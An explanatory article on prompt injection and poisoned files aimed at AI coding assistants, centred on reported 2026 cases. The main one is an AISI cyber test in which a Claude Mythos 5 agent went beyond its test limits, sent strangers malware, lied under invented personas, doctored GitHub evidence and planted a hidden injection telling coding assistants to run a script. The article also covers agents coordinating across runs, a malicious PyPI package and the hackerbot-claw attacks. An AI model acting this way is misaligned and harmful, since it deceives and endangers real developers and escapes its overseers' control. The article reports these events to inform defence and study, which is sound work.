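# AI agents that try to make people run malicious code, and poisoned files aimed at AI coding assistants

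## How can a message or a text file make a computer run harmful code?

Harmful code does nothing until something starts it. Attackers have long had two ways to start their code on another person's computer: they can exploit a flaw in software that already runs there, or they can get the owner to start the code, for example with a fake invoice or an urgent request from a supposed colleague. The second method is called social engineering, which means deceiving or pressing a person into an action that helps an attacker. AI coding assistants, which read a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine, give attackers a third way, because a few sentences in a file can lead the assistant to start the code. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, itself sent messages and files to real people to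 get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no resulting real-world harm.

### Agents, tool calls and privileges

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself, so engineers wrap it in an ordinary program, called a harness, and give it descriptions of tools that can, for example, read a file, search the web or run a command. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives details such as which file to read. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes another request or a final answer.

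An AI agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, which works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent more briefly, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, can remain in the logs, where investigators can read it.

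A coding assistant, such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is an AI agent that reads and edits a developer's files and can run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what may happen when a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The assistant runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The developer makes one short request, and the assistant is designed to choose each later step based on what it has found. Whoever wrote the text it finds therefore has some influence over what it does next.

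Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date tools with this much freedom to 2024. Earlier products completed lines of code in an editor (from 2020) or wrote code in a chat window (from 2022), and a person normally still had to put the code in place and run it.

An operating system generally decides what a program may do based on the user account that started it. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's own account, so its commands can read, change and delete whatever the developer can. Anthropic gives Claude Code terminal access to any command the user could run. On many machines, this access includes the keys for logging in to company servers and the passwords for publishing software. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* likewise warns that agents running locally have direct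 access to system resources and do not run inside a container (a walled-off environment for running programs). If the assistant works on a remote server or in the cloud, its commands have the access available there, as Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* points out.

Makers of coding assistants put two main controls on this power. An approval prompt is a dialog in which the assistant asks the user to allow an action. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that approval determines whether an action can go ahead without asking the user, while sandboxing determines which files and networks the resulting process can touch. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the assistant asks before it runs most commands, but an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account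 can, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

AI coding assistants can usually read files without asking permission. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, on Microsoft's code editor, explains that asking the user to approve every action would be tedious, so some standard tools, including file reading, run automatically. This makes sense if reading is harmless, but for a language model it isn't always.

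A cyber classifier is a filter, separate from the model, that blocks requests or outputs that look like hacking. Unlike the two controls, it is mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model for cyberattacks.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as material to work on but obeys as if its user had written it. Willison (2022) introduced the name on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which discussed an experiment that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to print a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the request that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model.

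Willison saw a security flaw in this, because developers were already selling software built the same way. A translation app, for example, joined the developer's instruction and the customer's text into one string and sent it to the model. Willison named the attack prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that combine a visitor's input with a database command, which lets the visitor type in a command of their own. Websites can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison wanted something similar for language models, but four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to not knowing how to stop the attack reliably. A note added to the first post in April 2023 describes separating instructions from input as extremely difficult, if not impossible,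 with the way current models are built.

Willison named the flaw but was not the first to find it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts how the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its correspondence on 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the original report and Goodside with making the problem public.

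*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix used for databases has not carried over to language models. A database has separate places for commands and for data. A language model receives the developer's request and a stranger's file in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments into which it divides all text, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. David C accepts that engineers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted parts or training the model to give them less weight. But these measures add a distinction between commands and data that the technology does not have built in, so he thinks the flaw may never go away entirely. This is a forecast without proof, though Willison had reached much the same view more than two years earlier.

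David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The label fits coding assistants well because the assistant that reads the file has access to the developer's machine, but the stranger who wrote the file does not.

Goodside's experiment was a direct prompt injection, in which the user enters the text. The victim, if there is one, is the company whose app misbehaves. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker, who never uses the system, writes text that it will read later while doing a task for someone else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's screening software to approve the application.

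Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and described how the injected text could reach a model. The text can sit on a web page or in a code repository until a model retrieves it. An attacker can also send it directly, for instance by email to someone whose mail program has an AI assistant, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. They likened a model processing text it has fetched from outside to a computer running a stranger's program.

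In 2023 this was still partly an analogy, because most models could do little besides write text. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection into a traditional chatbot produces a bad answer, which the user can reject, whereas a coding assistant can run commands in a terminal. When a developer asks for something ordinary, the assistant reads through the project to prepare, and one file contains an injected instruction that looks like a routine setup step. The assistant treats the instruction as part of the job and writes a tool call, and the harness runs the command with the developer's privileges.

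The file in that sequence is a poisoned file, which is written so that a coding assistant that opens or loads it takes a harmful action. It doesn't need to contain any program code. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or a rules file, are particularly useful to an attacker because they set out how a coding assistant should behave in a project, and the assistant is supposed to follow them.

### How code passes between strangers

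Most of the cases involve open-source software, which anybody may read, use and change. Each project keeps its files in a repository, which also records every change to them. Many repositories are on the website GitHub, where anyone with a free account can usually post an issue (a public bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. They are often volunteers, and much of their work is judging code from people they have never met.

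Programmers usually share finished code as a package, a bundle that others can install by name with a single command. That command also downloads the packages that the first one relies on, and any that those rely on, so a small program may contain the work of hundreds of strangers. Some packages run a script during installation. Add-ons for coding assistants spread in much the same way, and Microsoft warns that they too can include code that runs on the user's machine.

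A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust and install. If an attacker gets one harmful change past a project's maintainer, users will download it themselves with the next update, so the attacker does not need to contact them. The part of the change that does the harm when it runs, for example by stealing passwords, is called the payload.

Open projects also contain a lot of text written by outsiders, and coding assistants read it. The weakest attacker that Maloyan and Namiot consider can only publish web pages or place content in repositories, such as issues, pull requests and code comments. That is enough for an indirect prompt injection.

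### Three routes to someone else's machine

**An agent persuades a person to run code.** Suppose an AI agent writes to the maintainer of a calendar program under an invented user's name. It reports that the program crashes on leap days and attaches a script that it claims will reproduce the crash. The maintainer runs the script, which instead changes the desktop background. The deception was entirely in the message, and the computer worked as designed by running a program its owner had started. Human attackers have done this for decades, and an agent can do it with no person writing the messages.

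**An attacker sends a file, and the recipient's coding assistant acts on it.** The attacker may be a human or an agent. For example, a developer receives a small project by email, with a polite request for help with its page layout. The developer first opens the folder in a coding assistant and asks for a summary. One of the documents contains a sentence asking AI tools to start by creating an empty file named "hello" on the desktop. The assistant creates the file and then gives a good summary. The request for a summary triggered the action, although it seemed like a careful first step and the developer never ran the project or saw the sentence.

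**An attacker can leave harmful text in a public place for other assistants to read.** Someone posts a bug report on the repository of a recipe website, and its last line asks any AI system handling the report to play the computer's alert sound. The maintainer's assistant, which sorts new reports overnight, reads the line and plays the sound. Whoever posted the report sent nothing to the maintainer directly and may not have known that the assistant existed. The same line could trigger the sound for any other developer whose assistant reads that page.

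An attack can combine these routes. A friendly message may persuade someone to open a poisoned file, and a pull request may contain both code for a maintainer to approve and instructions for the maintainer's assistant to follow. The agent in AISI's test tried all three routes.

In each case, sending the text is only an attempt. The person may refuse, or the assistant may ignore the planted sentence or stop at an approval prompt. If the code does run, it may be inside a container, where it can reach only what the container exposes. A machine is compromised only when the payload has run with real privileges and given the attacker access or done damage. Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant carried out the harmful action. Researchers often measure this rate on test machines, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that anyone outside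 the laboratory was harmed.

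## What did the agent do in the UK AI Security Institute's test?

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks without affecting real systems. In these tests, an AI agent has to break into the network on its own and retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent also acted on the live internet in ways the test did not allow. AISI counted 19 of these "unsanctioned" actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

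The most serious ones came from a single Mythos 5 run, in which the agent tried to get malware into a stranger's open-source program and invented people to vouch for it. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in a blog post and a longer technical report that did not name the project or the people. On 20 August, Reuters (2026) named the project and the student who had raised the alarm, after checking the student's story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

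### The set-up

Both ranges are called "Doing Life", and one is harder than the other. Gooding, who summarized the technical report for the security company Socket in *UK Cyber Test*, writes that each agent worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) with the tools that professional penetration testers use. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were told to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve the final flag. Their prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone.

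AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. Both choices were common in such tests. But the prompt didn't specify which uses of the internet were forbidden, and it didn't rule out deceiving people. AISI also had no monitor that could stop individual actions as they happened. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out, but strangers on the internet had much less protection. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an analysis by the risk-management company Chaos Labs, describes the prompt as really the only primary boundary on the agents' behaviour.

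In some runs the prompt was also wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that agents on the harder range mistakenly received the prompt for the easier one. That prompt put the intended entry point off limits, so an agent that took it literally had no permitted way to finish. According to Gooding, the error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI thinks the error explains the misbehaviour only partly at most, because agents in some other runs misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

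Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and five other models for the remaining 44. AISI lists no unsanctioned action by any of those five. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, while Mythos 5's came from nine, or about a fifth of its runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against using these figures to measure how much worse Mythos 5 behaves, since AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another, because some agents found and used things that others had left online. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent following one plan, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

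AISI stresses that the public cannot get either model in the configuration it tested. The released version of Mythos 5 may still be closer to the tested one than this suggests. Anthropic offers it by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it ships without the safety classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, the version on general release.

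### A target chosen by mistake

The main run lasted 34.5 hours. Early on, the Mythos 5 agent failed to find a way into the simulated network and began searching the internet, including GitHub, for words connected with the range's fictional setting. One public repository had such a word in its name. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose public email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in its machine's DNS cache, a record of the internet names a computer has recently looked up. The agent took these two coincidences as evidence that the developers and their software were part of the exercise, but neither developer had anything to do with AISI.

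The agent settled on a program called myNetwork, which scans computer networks. It reasoned that a machine inside the range would automatically download and run the program's next release, so if it got malicious code into myNetwork and the maintainer then published a new version, it could take control of the machine. This would have been a supply-chain attack on a simulated machine through real software. The Hacker News judged every step of the reasoning wrong, but the program's users would still have been at risk if the maintainer had accepted the code.

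The agent prepared much as a human attacker would. It collected the two developers' email addresses and confirmed that one was active. It used their past GitHub activity to estimate when its target would be online. It tried to open accounts under invented names through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, but failed GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. When it connected through a different relay, no test appeared, and it created the accounts.

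### The pull request

The agent used an account called miraholt31 to open a pull request on myNetwork. The proposed change contained a working bug fix and a dropper, a small piece of code that brings further malware onto a computer. In the accompanying message, the agent asked the maintainer to merge the change (accept it into the program) and said it had reviewed the change and thought it was ready.

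The Hacker News explains that after a merge, other developers on the project would have run the malware on their own machines. The project's release process would also have built it into the installers, passing it on to anyone who later downloaded the program.

AISI found three successive payloads during the run. Gooding writes that they included code meant to stay inactive on the machines that projects use for automatic testing, where somebody might have noticed it. They also included code that fetched a further script after installation while making the installation appear successful. According to Chaos Labs, the earlier versions could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had merged them and someone had then run them. The final version depended on an address that existed only inside the cyber range, so it would not have worked on anyone else's computer, but neither the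 maintainer nor the users had any easy way of knowing this.

### Messages to the maintainers and their coding assistants

Without waiting for the maintainer to read the pull request, the agent wrote to both developers under made-up identities. It also used a legitimate file-transfer service to send them five transfers, each with an invented sender. Three carried no malware and were meant to persuade the maintainer to merge the pull request and release a new version. The other two contained payloads that the recipient, or the recipient's coding assistant, was meant to run. According to SC Media, the agent hoped to get a developer's GitHub credentials, with which it could have merged the pull request itself.

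AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of the transfers. For these five, its statement that it found no resulting harm is therefore based on the absence of any sign that the payloads ran, which is weaker evidence than a recorded refusal. There is still some reason to trust the statement, because the one time a person did run the agent's code, the agent got access and the review of its run revealed this. A second success would probably have left similar traces.

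The agent also targeted coding assistants directly. It opened an issue on myPhotos, which SC Media identifies as another project by the same developer. The visible text reported that the program crashed on startup. The issue also contained a prompt injection that GitHub does not show on the page but that software reading the issue receives in full. This hidden text addressed Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor by name and told them to download and run a script. The agent presented the script as a way to reproduce the bug, a routine step for an assistant handling a new report.

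No published account describes a coding assistant obeying the hidden text. The maintainer's assistant may never have opened the issue, or it may have read the instruction and ignored it. The issue is evidence that an agent will plant a prompt injection in a public place without being told to, but it doesn't establish how well such an injection works.

The agent also left a fake notice for the next AI agent that came by, according to AISI's diagram of the run. The notice was made to look as if a bot had written it, and it described the pull request as already approved and ready to merge. A coding assistant with the power to merge changes might have taken that as permission.

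*Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, cites the technical report as saying that some of the model's internal guardrails kept the agent from hacking more extensively, though they did not stop it from lying to the developers.

### The student who objected

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships that summer without success. Demir came across myNetwork while looking for open-source projects to contribute to, hoping to build a portfolio. Demir wrote on the project's page that the pull request contained "a hidden malware dropper".

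Demir also deliberately ran the agent's code in an isolated Docker container to see what it would do, but published accounts differ on when. In Gooding's account, Demir recognised the malicious instructions in the myPhotos issue, tested the code and then warned the maintainer. AISI's diagram shows the same order. SC Media reports that Demir gave the warning first and tested the code later, after the argument on GitHub had given Demir doubts. The order matters little for the outcome, and Demir may have looked at the code more than once.

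The main run came closest to success when Demir knowingly ran the code in a container. The agent briefly had full administrative control inside the container. It inspected its surroundings, tried to secure lasting access, and watched for GitHub credentials, but it recovered nothing. AISI found no evidence that it got out of the container or reached anything else of Demir's, and no machine was compromised. The result could have been quite different if Demir had run the same code directly on a laptop that held passwords.

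The agent denied the public warning, writing from the miraholt31 account, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then posted from a second GitHub account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program. As Brandt, it claimed to have reviewed the code independently and found no malware, and it pressed the maintainer to accept the change. It also used the first account to thank Brandt for the independent verification.

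The agent had planned this effect. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's diagram, it decided to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is one of the clearest pieces of evidence in the case. A model can make a false statement by mistake, but it is hard to see how a mistake would lead it to space out two comments so that readers would take one author for two.

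While the two accounts were arguing, the agent was changing the evidence. A repository records every change, so anyone could have looked up what the pull request had contained. But the owner of a branch (a separate line of work on the code) can overwrite that record, and the agent did. It also edited some of its earlier posts. Later it changed its explanation, saying that the malicious code had existed but was left over from private testing and had been included by accident. The second account backed that story too. AISI found that the agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

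Demir thought both accounts belonged to people. The replies were detailed enough that Demir began to wonder whether the accusation was unfair, Reuters reports. Demir then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code. Its answer confirmed the suspicion, and Demir stood by the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

The attempted supply-chain attack on myNetwork therefore failed. The malicious code never entered the project, so no user could have downloaded it from there. In its blog post, AISI gives much of the credit to a human maintainer who caught and refused the code, but the order of events suggests that Demir deserves at least as much. The maintainer refused the code after Demir, a stranger, had publicly explained what was wrong with it, and nobody has established what the maintainer would have done without that warning. Reuters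 could not reach the maintainer for comment. AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

In the technical report, AISI called this the first time it had seen such severe deception aimed at a real person in the real world without anyone telling the agent to deceive. Earlier deception by AI agents, such as the cases documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, targeted automated graders, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. In later experiments for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agent understood that Demir and the maintainer were real, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

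### Separate runs that found each other

AISI ran its tests separately, with no intended way for agents in different runs to communicate. But all the agents could reach GitHub, which turned out to give them a way to do so.

In a second serious Mythos 5 run, the agent created 145 repositories, 33 software releases, four gists (short files shared by link) and four organisations on GitHub, according to Chaos Labs. In one of the public gists, it included an access token, which works like a password for an account. Gooding says the token was there so that the agent's payload could exchange messages with the agent through GitHub. Agents in other runs found the token and took control of the account.

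They then posted messages for each other in a shared repository, though nobody had arranged for them to work together. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with any others working on the same challenge, and gave instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. The Record describes a set of rules that one agent wrote for the rest, asking them to share any solutions they found and advising them on how to avoid reaching GitHub's limit on requests per account.

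The agents' cooperation was limited to sharing a login, some files and a page of notes. They had the same assignment and searched the same website for the same unusual words, so it isn't surprising that some of them found each other's work. Still, the cooperation undermined the test in a way that AISI had not foreseen. A mistake by one agent, such as leaving a working token in public, could change what happened in a run that was supposed to be independent of it.

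The same Mythos 5 run produced the most successful executions in the incident. The agent put malicious code in the files that describe software packages, in repositories that Dependabot processes. Dependabot is a GitHub service that checks which outside packages a project relies on and proposes updates. It sometimes has to run a package's code to do this, and the agent's code ran in at least 53 Dependabot containers.

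All 53 executions took place in containers that GitHub designed to run untrusted code and isolate it from everything else, so none of them counts as compromising a machine. AISI found no evidence that the agent's code escaped from any container or that the agent compromised GitHub's underlying systems. The executions do show that the payload worked and that an automatic service would run it without anyone being deceived.

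GitHub eventually suspended the account. The agent submitted an appeal in which it posed as a human and asked GitHub to restore the account.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions resulted partly from what Mythos 5 had left behind. OpenAI says its model found the exposed token and used it to check whether a system inside the range was regularly contacting GitHub or another update service. It also tried to get around limits on the account and registered accounts with outside network providers. In the second action, it made a server on its test machine reachable from the public internet. The server held payloads for a known flaw in software on the range. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server, which disappeared when the evaluation ended.

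The public facts support OpenAI's presentation of its model's conduct as minor, though the company has an interest in presenting it that way. GPT-5.6 Sol took over an account that wasn't its own and put dangerous material where outsiders could reach it. AISI considered both actions out of bounds and unnecessary for the task. But the model was still trying to get into the simulated network, and neither action involved deceiving a developer or changing anyone's software.

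### How AISI found out

Nobody at AISI was watching the agents closely enough to see the pull request when it was opened. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor. Risky Bulletin notes that this was odd because the agents had legitimate internet access and no need to disguise their traffic. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub.

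The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the affected machines. It also suspended staff access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

The one-hour response was quick, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders or on outside services for up to three days without anyone at AISI noticing. If the agent in the main run had not used Tor, the activity might have gone on for longer. Demir, who had no connection to the institute, recognised the attack from what was visible on a public web page.

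Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, 212,840 messages in total, first with automated screening and then by hand. That review produced the count of 19. AISI told GitHub what it had found, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left on the site, and got in touch with the people the agents had contacted. Demir learned only then that the two accounts had belonged to an AI agent. OpenAI says it was notified on 3 August, the day before publication. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas under its rules on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

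AISI also began checking about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour it might have missed. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, the government department it says oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer.

In August, AISI said its investigation had not identified any harm. In its analysis of the model's behaviour, published on 23 October, AISI (2026) made the stronger claim that "no real-world harm was caused". That is fair if harm means stolen data, damaged systems or infected users, but it leaves out GitHub's clean-up work and the hours a student and a volunteer maintainer spent dealing with an attacker who did not exist.

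## Have other AI agents tried to get their code onto strangers' machines?

Yes, and the best-documented case involved the same model. On 18 July 2026, a week before AISI's tests began, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It did this during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found out six days later. Fifteen real systems ran the code, and the agent used credentials from one to enter a company's database. Earlier in the year, an account describing itself as an AI agent attacked several open-source projects through the systems that automatically check and build their code.

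### The package on PyPI

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent's task was to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag, much as in AISI's test. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercise. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, but a misconfiguration gave the agent internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, and the model ran without cyber classifiers.

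The agent found instructions in the fictional company's files telling new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it, exposing their credentials. Anthropic wrote in a second report, on 9 September, that this may have been the intended solution. Publishing the package would have put nobody at risk in a sealed test with an imitation of PyPI.

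Getting an account took most of the session. The agent needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, found none, and then looked for money to pay for one, including by trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, but it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The agent had settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions and published the package at around the 1,400th. It was preparing a second package when the session timed out.

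Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

### Who installed the package, and who removed it

Anthropic reported in July that 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, but it identified only one, a security company's malware scanner. Based on that report, the other 14 could have been ordinary developers' computers. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in sandboxes to see whether they are dangerous.

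Public download records fit this explanation. Someone posting as Boyd in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the package as "mlflow-ui". The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked this against the records and found 19 downloads that day through pip, Python's standard installer. The genuine package, mlflow, had about 778,000. The figures of 19 and 15 are compatible because one system can download a package more than once and the agent published three versions. When an unknown package is available for less than an hour, most of its downloads will come from machines that examine everything new.

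The sandboxes should have made the code harmless, and Anthropic reports no damage from 14 of the 15 installations. In the other, the scanner exposed its own credentials to the code it was supposed to be checking, and the agent used them to get into the vendor's live database. Anthropic believes that this scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The agent compromised a real company, and in that respect the PyPI case went further than anything in AISI's test.

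However, it involved much less deception. The agent registered an account for a false purpose, but neither of Anthropic's reports describes it writing to a developer or inventing people to vouch for its code. Machines installed the package automatically, so there is no sign that the agent deceived any person. At AISI, the same model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, conduct that Anthropic itself considers severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

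Accounts of the package's removal differ. Anthropic's July report says PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically after roughly an hour. Hakan found in PyPI's change records that the site had quarantined the project within 18 minutes of its publication. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports in *KI außer Kontrolle* ("AI out of control", 2026) that a cybersecurity expert in Vienna spotted the malware and warned about it. All of this could be true if the expert's warning triggered an automatic quarantine. In that case, "automatically removed" leaves out the person who noticed the malware, much as AISI's first account gave Demir too little credit.

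Hakan also estimates that, without the quick removal, the agent could have collected about 7,800 sets of credentials if one per cent of the people who installed mlflow that day had installed the false package instead. This is a guess, and probably a high one, because each of those people would have had to ask for the wrong name, and the agent had taken that name from the exercise rather than choosing it to catch them.

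The vendor whose database the agent entered was one of three organisations that Anthropic's July report covered. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of the report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had only started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

### Agents that broke in without anyone's help

OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking out of an isolated test environment on 9 July. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

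Anthropic's reports include three incidents besides the PyPI one. In the most damaging, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into another company's application. The third incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

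In these cases the agents used weak passwords and software flaws to attack systems that were already running, without needing a person or a coding assistant to start anything. Some of these attacks did more damage than the PyPI package, but approval prompts and careful maintainers could not have stopped them, so they have little bearing on how harmful code gets past people.

### hackerbot-claw

The attacks by hackerbot-claw took place in February 2026, five months before the two Mythos 5 cases. Sharma (2026) gives the most detailed account in *hackerbot-claw*. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against this kind of attack, and the post advertises the product several times. However, much of the post's evidence comes from build logs and pull requests on GitHub.

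The account appeared on GitHub on 20 February, according to Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw*. Over the next ten days it opened at least a dozen pull requests on seven projects, including one from Microsoft and one from the monitoring company DataDog. On its profile, the account called itself an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. It also said that it scanned public projects for known weaknesses in their automatic checks and then tried to exploit them.

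Many projects on GitHub automatically run checks on a temporary machine whenever someone opens a pull request, for example to test whether the program still works. GitHub normally gives a stranger's pull request very limited permissions, but a project can configure a check to run with the project's own permissions. If that check also runs files from the pull request, the stranger's code gets those permissions before any maintainer has read it.

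This meant that hackerbot-claw did not have to persuade anyone. On some projects it only had to open a pull request, and on others it also posted a short comment to start the check, which any GitHub user could have done. It tried six times in 18 hours on awesome-go, a very popular list of software for the Go programming language. The first four attempts failed, but on the last it obtained a token that allowed it to change the project's files.

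Published counts of hackerbot-claw's successes vary. Sharma's post gives both "at least 4" and at least six of seven projects, while InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) gives five. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, lists only three as confirmed: awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. The lowest figure is the safest. For Microsoft's and DataDog's projects, Sharma infers that the code ran largely from unexplained pauses of more than two minutes in steps that should have finished almost at once. The pauses are reasonable evidence, but weaker than the log for Trivy, which shows the malicious code being fetched. DataDog fixed its checks within nine hours, which suggests that its engineers took the attack seriously.

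Trivy suffered by far the most damage. It is a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and thousands of organisations use it. The attacker stole an access token through one of the project's checks and used it 19 minutes later to write directly to the repository. The attacker then made the repository private, put an empty one in its place, and deleted years of published releases. Aqua Security restored the project but had to rebuild some of its download services.

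The stolen access also gave the attacker a route to developers' computers. Sharma reports that someone used it to publish a suspicious version of Trivy's code-editor extension on a public marketplace, and Cohen counts two malicious releases. In *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, Robert puts the exposure at about 34 hours and cites the security company Socket, which described the technique as prompt injection aimed at AI agents on users' machines. Sharma treats the extension as a possible danger to people who installed it but reports no confirmed victims. Still, publishing the extension was the closest hackerbot-claw came to a full supply-chain attack, because an extension runs on a developer's own machine.

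On a project called ambient-code, the account targeted a coding assistant instead of the build system. The project used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. It had told the assistant to start by reading CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, and its settings let the assistant load that file from a stranger's pull request. hackerbot-claw replaced the file's 109 lines of documentation with instructions to deface the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

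The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers. hackerbot-claw tried again with a subtler version written to look like ordinary review policy, and the assistant refused that too.

Even if the model had complied, the assistant might not have been able to do much damage, because its permitted commands let it read pull requests and post comments but not change files. It could still have posted the false approval, so the refusal mattered. Two refusals by one model are too few to show how reliable such refusals are, and the attacker's request was fairly conspicuous.

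It is unclear how much a human directed hackerbot-claw. The claim that it was autonomous comes from the account's own profile, and Cohen calls it only "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Pillar Security found that the account fetched content from a private file on a schedule, which shows that part of the operation was automated but not who wrote the file. Investigators in the Mythos 5 cases could read the agent's actions and chain of thought, but outsiders studying hackerbot-claw have mainly had the traces it left on GitHub, which has since removed the account.

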